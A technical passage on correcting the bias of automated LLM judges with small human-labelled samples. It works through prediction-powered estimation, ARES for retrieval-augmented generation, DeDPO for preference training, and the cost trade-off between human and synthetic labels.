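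The choice of which outputs to label also matters, because a developer who labels only the answers the evaluator is unsure about will get an average error that doesn't apply to the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies the method to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier human verdicts. The paper's method for ranking language models lets earlier verdicts guide which models people compare next.

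### How many labels the correction saves

The 200 human labels alone give a pass rate of 60% with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Adding 10,000 evaluator verdicts narrows the margin to 6.3 points, about as much as 29 more human labels would.

The saving is small because the evaluator makes many errors. If it had made only 7 false passes and 3 false fails on the 200 answers, the margin would have been 3.2 points, about what 880 human labels would give. With 30 errors of each kind, the margin would have been 7.7 points, which is worse than ignoring the evaluator.

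A refinement avoids that last outcome by blending the corrected rate with the plain human average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weight on the corrected rate that minimises the variance:

```
λ = Cov(f, y) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]
  = 0.118 / (1.02 × 0.2016) = 0.57
```

The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | Pass rate | Margin, in points | Human labels needed for the same margin |
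|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 60% | 6.8 | 200 |
| Corrected | 58% | 6.3 | 229 |
| Corrected and blended | 58.9% | 5.8 | 279 |

More evaluator verdicts would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, each human label is equivalent to at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. Here ρ is 0.54, so 200 human labels are equivalent to at most 281. To double the effective number of labels, ρ would have to be 0.71.

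Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it judges, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments on two benchmarks, the savings were usually even smaller, and they exceeded half only when the best models judged much weaker ones. The correction therefore saves the fewest human labels when evaluating new models that may be better than any available judge.

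Savings varied in other fields too. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six scientific questions, such as whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and needed 15% to 60% fewer labels than with the usual analysis to reach a conclusion.

### Why one correction doesn't fit every model

An evaluator's bias depends on the model it judges, even if its error rates stay the same. Dorner and colleagues write the bias as

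```
bias = share of bad outputs × chance of passing a bad one
     − share of good outputs × chance of failing a good one
```

In the example, the evaluator passes 34 of 80 bad answers (42.5%) and fails 10 of 120 good ones (8.3%). Its pass rate is therefore higher than the true share of good answers by 0.4 × 0.425 − 0.6 × 0.083 = 0.12, or 12 points. For a better model with 80% good answers, the same error rates give a bias of only 0.2 × 0.425 − 0.8 × 0.083 = 0.018, so the evaluator would pass about 82% of its answers. Subtracting the old 12 points would give an estimate of 70%, which is ten points too low and would hide half of the model's improvement.

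High agreement with people doesn't prevent this. The evaluator agrees with the human verdict on 78% of the labelled answers, and Dorner and colleagues prove that this level of agreement allows a bias of up to 22 points in either direction. Raw pass rates are certain to rank two models correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 44 points. To guarantee the correct ranking of models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

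A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and several better models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best of these models ranks last.

Another approach estimates the evaluator's two error rates and works backwards from them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose performance is uneven across different kinds of output. In its simplest form, the idea is to find the true pass rate p that would produce the 70% the evaluator reported:

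```
0.70 = 0.917 × p + 0.425 × (1 − p),   so   p = 0.56
```

This form can carry over to a model with a different share of good answers, as long as the evaluator's error rates stay the same. The results of Singh and colleagues suggest that these rates may change for newer models, so collecting new human labels is still safer.

### ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) combines synthetic training with this correction. It evaluates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up a passage and uses it to answer a question. Three small judges check whether the passage is relevant, whether the answer is supported by the passage, and whether the answer addresses the question.

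1. A language model with 11 billion parameters reads passages from the developer's own documents and writes a question and answer for each. The pipeline drops a question if a search with it doesn't return its own passage first.
2. Half of the synthetic negatives are easy ones, made with random passages or with answers to other questions. The other half are harder, with passages from the same document or answers written to contradict the passage.
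3. The judges, with about 300 million parameters each, train on these examples.
4. The judges score each system's outputs, and a human-labelled sample corrects the scores.

In the main test, the researchers ranked nine mock systems whose true success rates ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. The table averages Kendall's τ over six datasets and two of the criteria.

| Method | Human labels | Kendall's τ |
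|---|---|---|
| People label 150 outputs per system | 1,350 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, corrected | 300 | 0.86 |
| ARES judges, uncorrected | 300, to decide when to stop training | 0.88 |
| ARES judges, corrected | The same 300 | 0.92 |

ARES ranked the systems better than human labels alone, with 78% fewer labels. But the mock systems' bad outputs came from random sampling, much like those in the training data, so the test favoured the judges. The gain from 0.88 to 0.92 is also puzzling, because subtracting one shared average error from all nine scores would leave their order unchanged.

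A test on ten real systems is better evidence. In that test, the corrected judges averaged 0.95, the uncorrected ones 0.90 and human-label sampling 0.75. The corrected ranges contained the true rate more than 95% of the time, but they averaged 6 to 7 points wide, too wide to separate systems only a point or two apart.

The correction also worked with poor judges. On one set of chatbot replies, a judge with 62.5% accuracy led to an estimate that 47.8% of replies were faithful to their source, when the true figure was 45.8%. Some of that closeness was luck, since an estimate based on 200 labels would often be off by more. In another test, a judge trained on one dataset was right only 28.4% of the time on another, yet the ranking still reached a τ of 0.89. A judge can rank systems correctly if it passes good answers more often than bad ones, even if it fails most of both. The ranking became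 much less accurate when the data changed more. For judges trained on English text, τ fell to 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on code.

ARES needs enough labels, and they need to come from people. On one dataset, τ for passage relevance was 0.89 with 300 human labels but 0.44 with 100. Replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4 lowered τ in five of six comparisons, presumably because the scores then moved towards GPT-4's labels. ARES also uses the same human labels to decide when to stop training and to correct the scores, which violates the independence requirement. The effect is probably small, since the choice of stopping point carries little information about individual labels, but using separate samples would avoid it.

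### Correcting during training

The same subtraction works on a training loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on preference pairs, a quarter of them with human labels and the rest with labels from a vision-language model. Their method, DeDPO, has the vision-language model label every pair, including those that people have already labelled:

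```
loss = average over all pairs of L(synthetic label)
     + average over human-labelled pairs of [L(human label) − L(synthetic label)]
```

Here L is the usual pairwise loss under the given label. The bracketed term estimates how much the synthetic labels distort the loss, just as the 200 answers were used to estimate how much the evaluator distorted the pass rate.

In two example pairs, people prefer B, the synthetic label is A, and the model in training gives A a 70% chance. Only one of the pairs has a human label. The pull on the score difference is again the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted probability of A.

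| Method | Pair without a human label | Pair with a human label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on both | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Plain mixing | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| DeDPO | +0.3 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

DeDPO overcorrects the pairs that people labelled to offset the same mistakes in the pairs they didn't label. The correction is right on average if people label a random selection of pairs. With a small sample, it can still be too large or too small, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the method never does harm.

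The next table shows the average score that PickScore, a learned evaluator of images, gave to pictures from two generators.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| The same plus 3,750 synthetic, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same, with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With DeDPO, a quarter of the human labels gave about the same PickScore as the full set. However, PickScore was also used to select the training pairs, and with randomly chosen pairs the gain over plain mixing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.06. Human raters preferred DeDPO's images to those from plain mixing in 57% of comparisons for visual quality, excluding ties. On a second dataset, where synthetic labels matched human labels about 93% of the time, compared with 83% on the first, the gain in PickScore was only 0.02 to 0.03 because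 there was less bias to remove.

Training with DeDPO is guaranteed to approach the right result only if the labeller is independent of the training sample, and self-training violates this condition. A model trained on the human-labelled pairs tends to reproduce their labels, so the bracketed correction shrinks towards zero on those pairs, while the model's errors on the other pairs remain. In the experiments, DeDPO raised the PickScore of a self-trained model only from 21.79 to 21.84. DeDPO therefore offers little protection against confirmation bias unless the developer sets aside some human labels that the labeller has never seen.

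These experiments trained image generators, so they are indirect evidence about text evaluators. But the loss has the same form as a reward model's, and the correction isn't specific to images.

### Where human labels are worth buying

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a judge model compared the results with reference answers.

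Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell, in one case from 87.6% to 79.4%. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human-labelled pairs, and models trained on the best human dataset for helpfulness hardly improved with that many. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summarisation. The judge and the model that labelled the synthetic data may share some preferences, which would favour the synthetic data. However, on 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

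Mixing human and synthetic data did not combine their strengths. With a $13,000 budget, 95% to 99% of it spent on human data, one model won 52% to 56% of summarisation comparisons, compared with 59% using human data alone and 72% using the best synthetic set. Mixing also added almost nothing for the Self-Taught Evaluator. None of these mixtures used a correction like DeDPO's.

Human labels also differed in quality. Banerjee and colleagues included a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Comments can score well for being funny or visible as well as for being helpful.

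A small number of human labels therefore seems more useful for checking and correcting than for training. At $1.30 each, 230 labelled pairs cost about $300, and training on them for summarisation lowered one model's win rate from 41% to 20%. In the worked example, 200 labels were enough to show that the evaluator's pass rate was about 12 points too high. Expert labels would cost more, but the number needed for a given margin of error would be similar.
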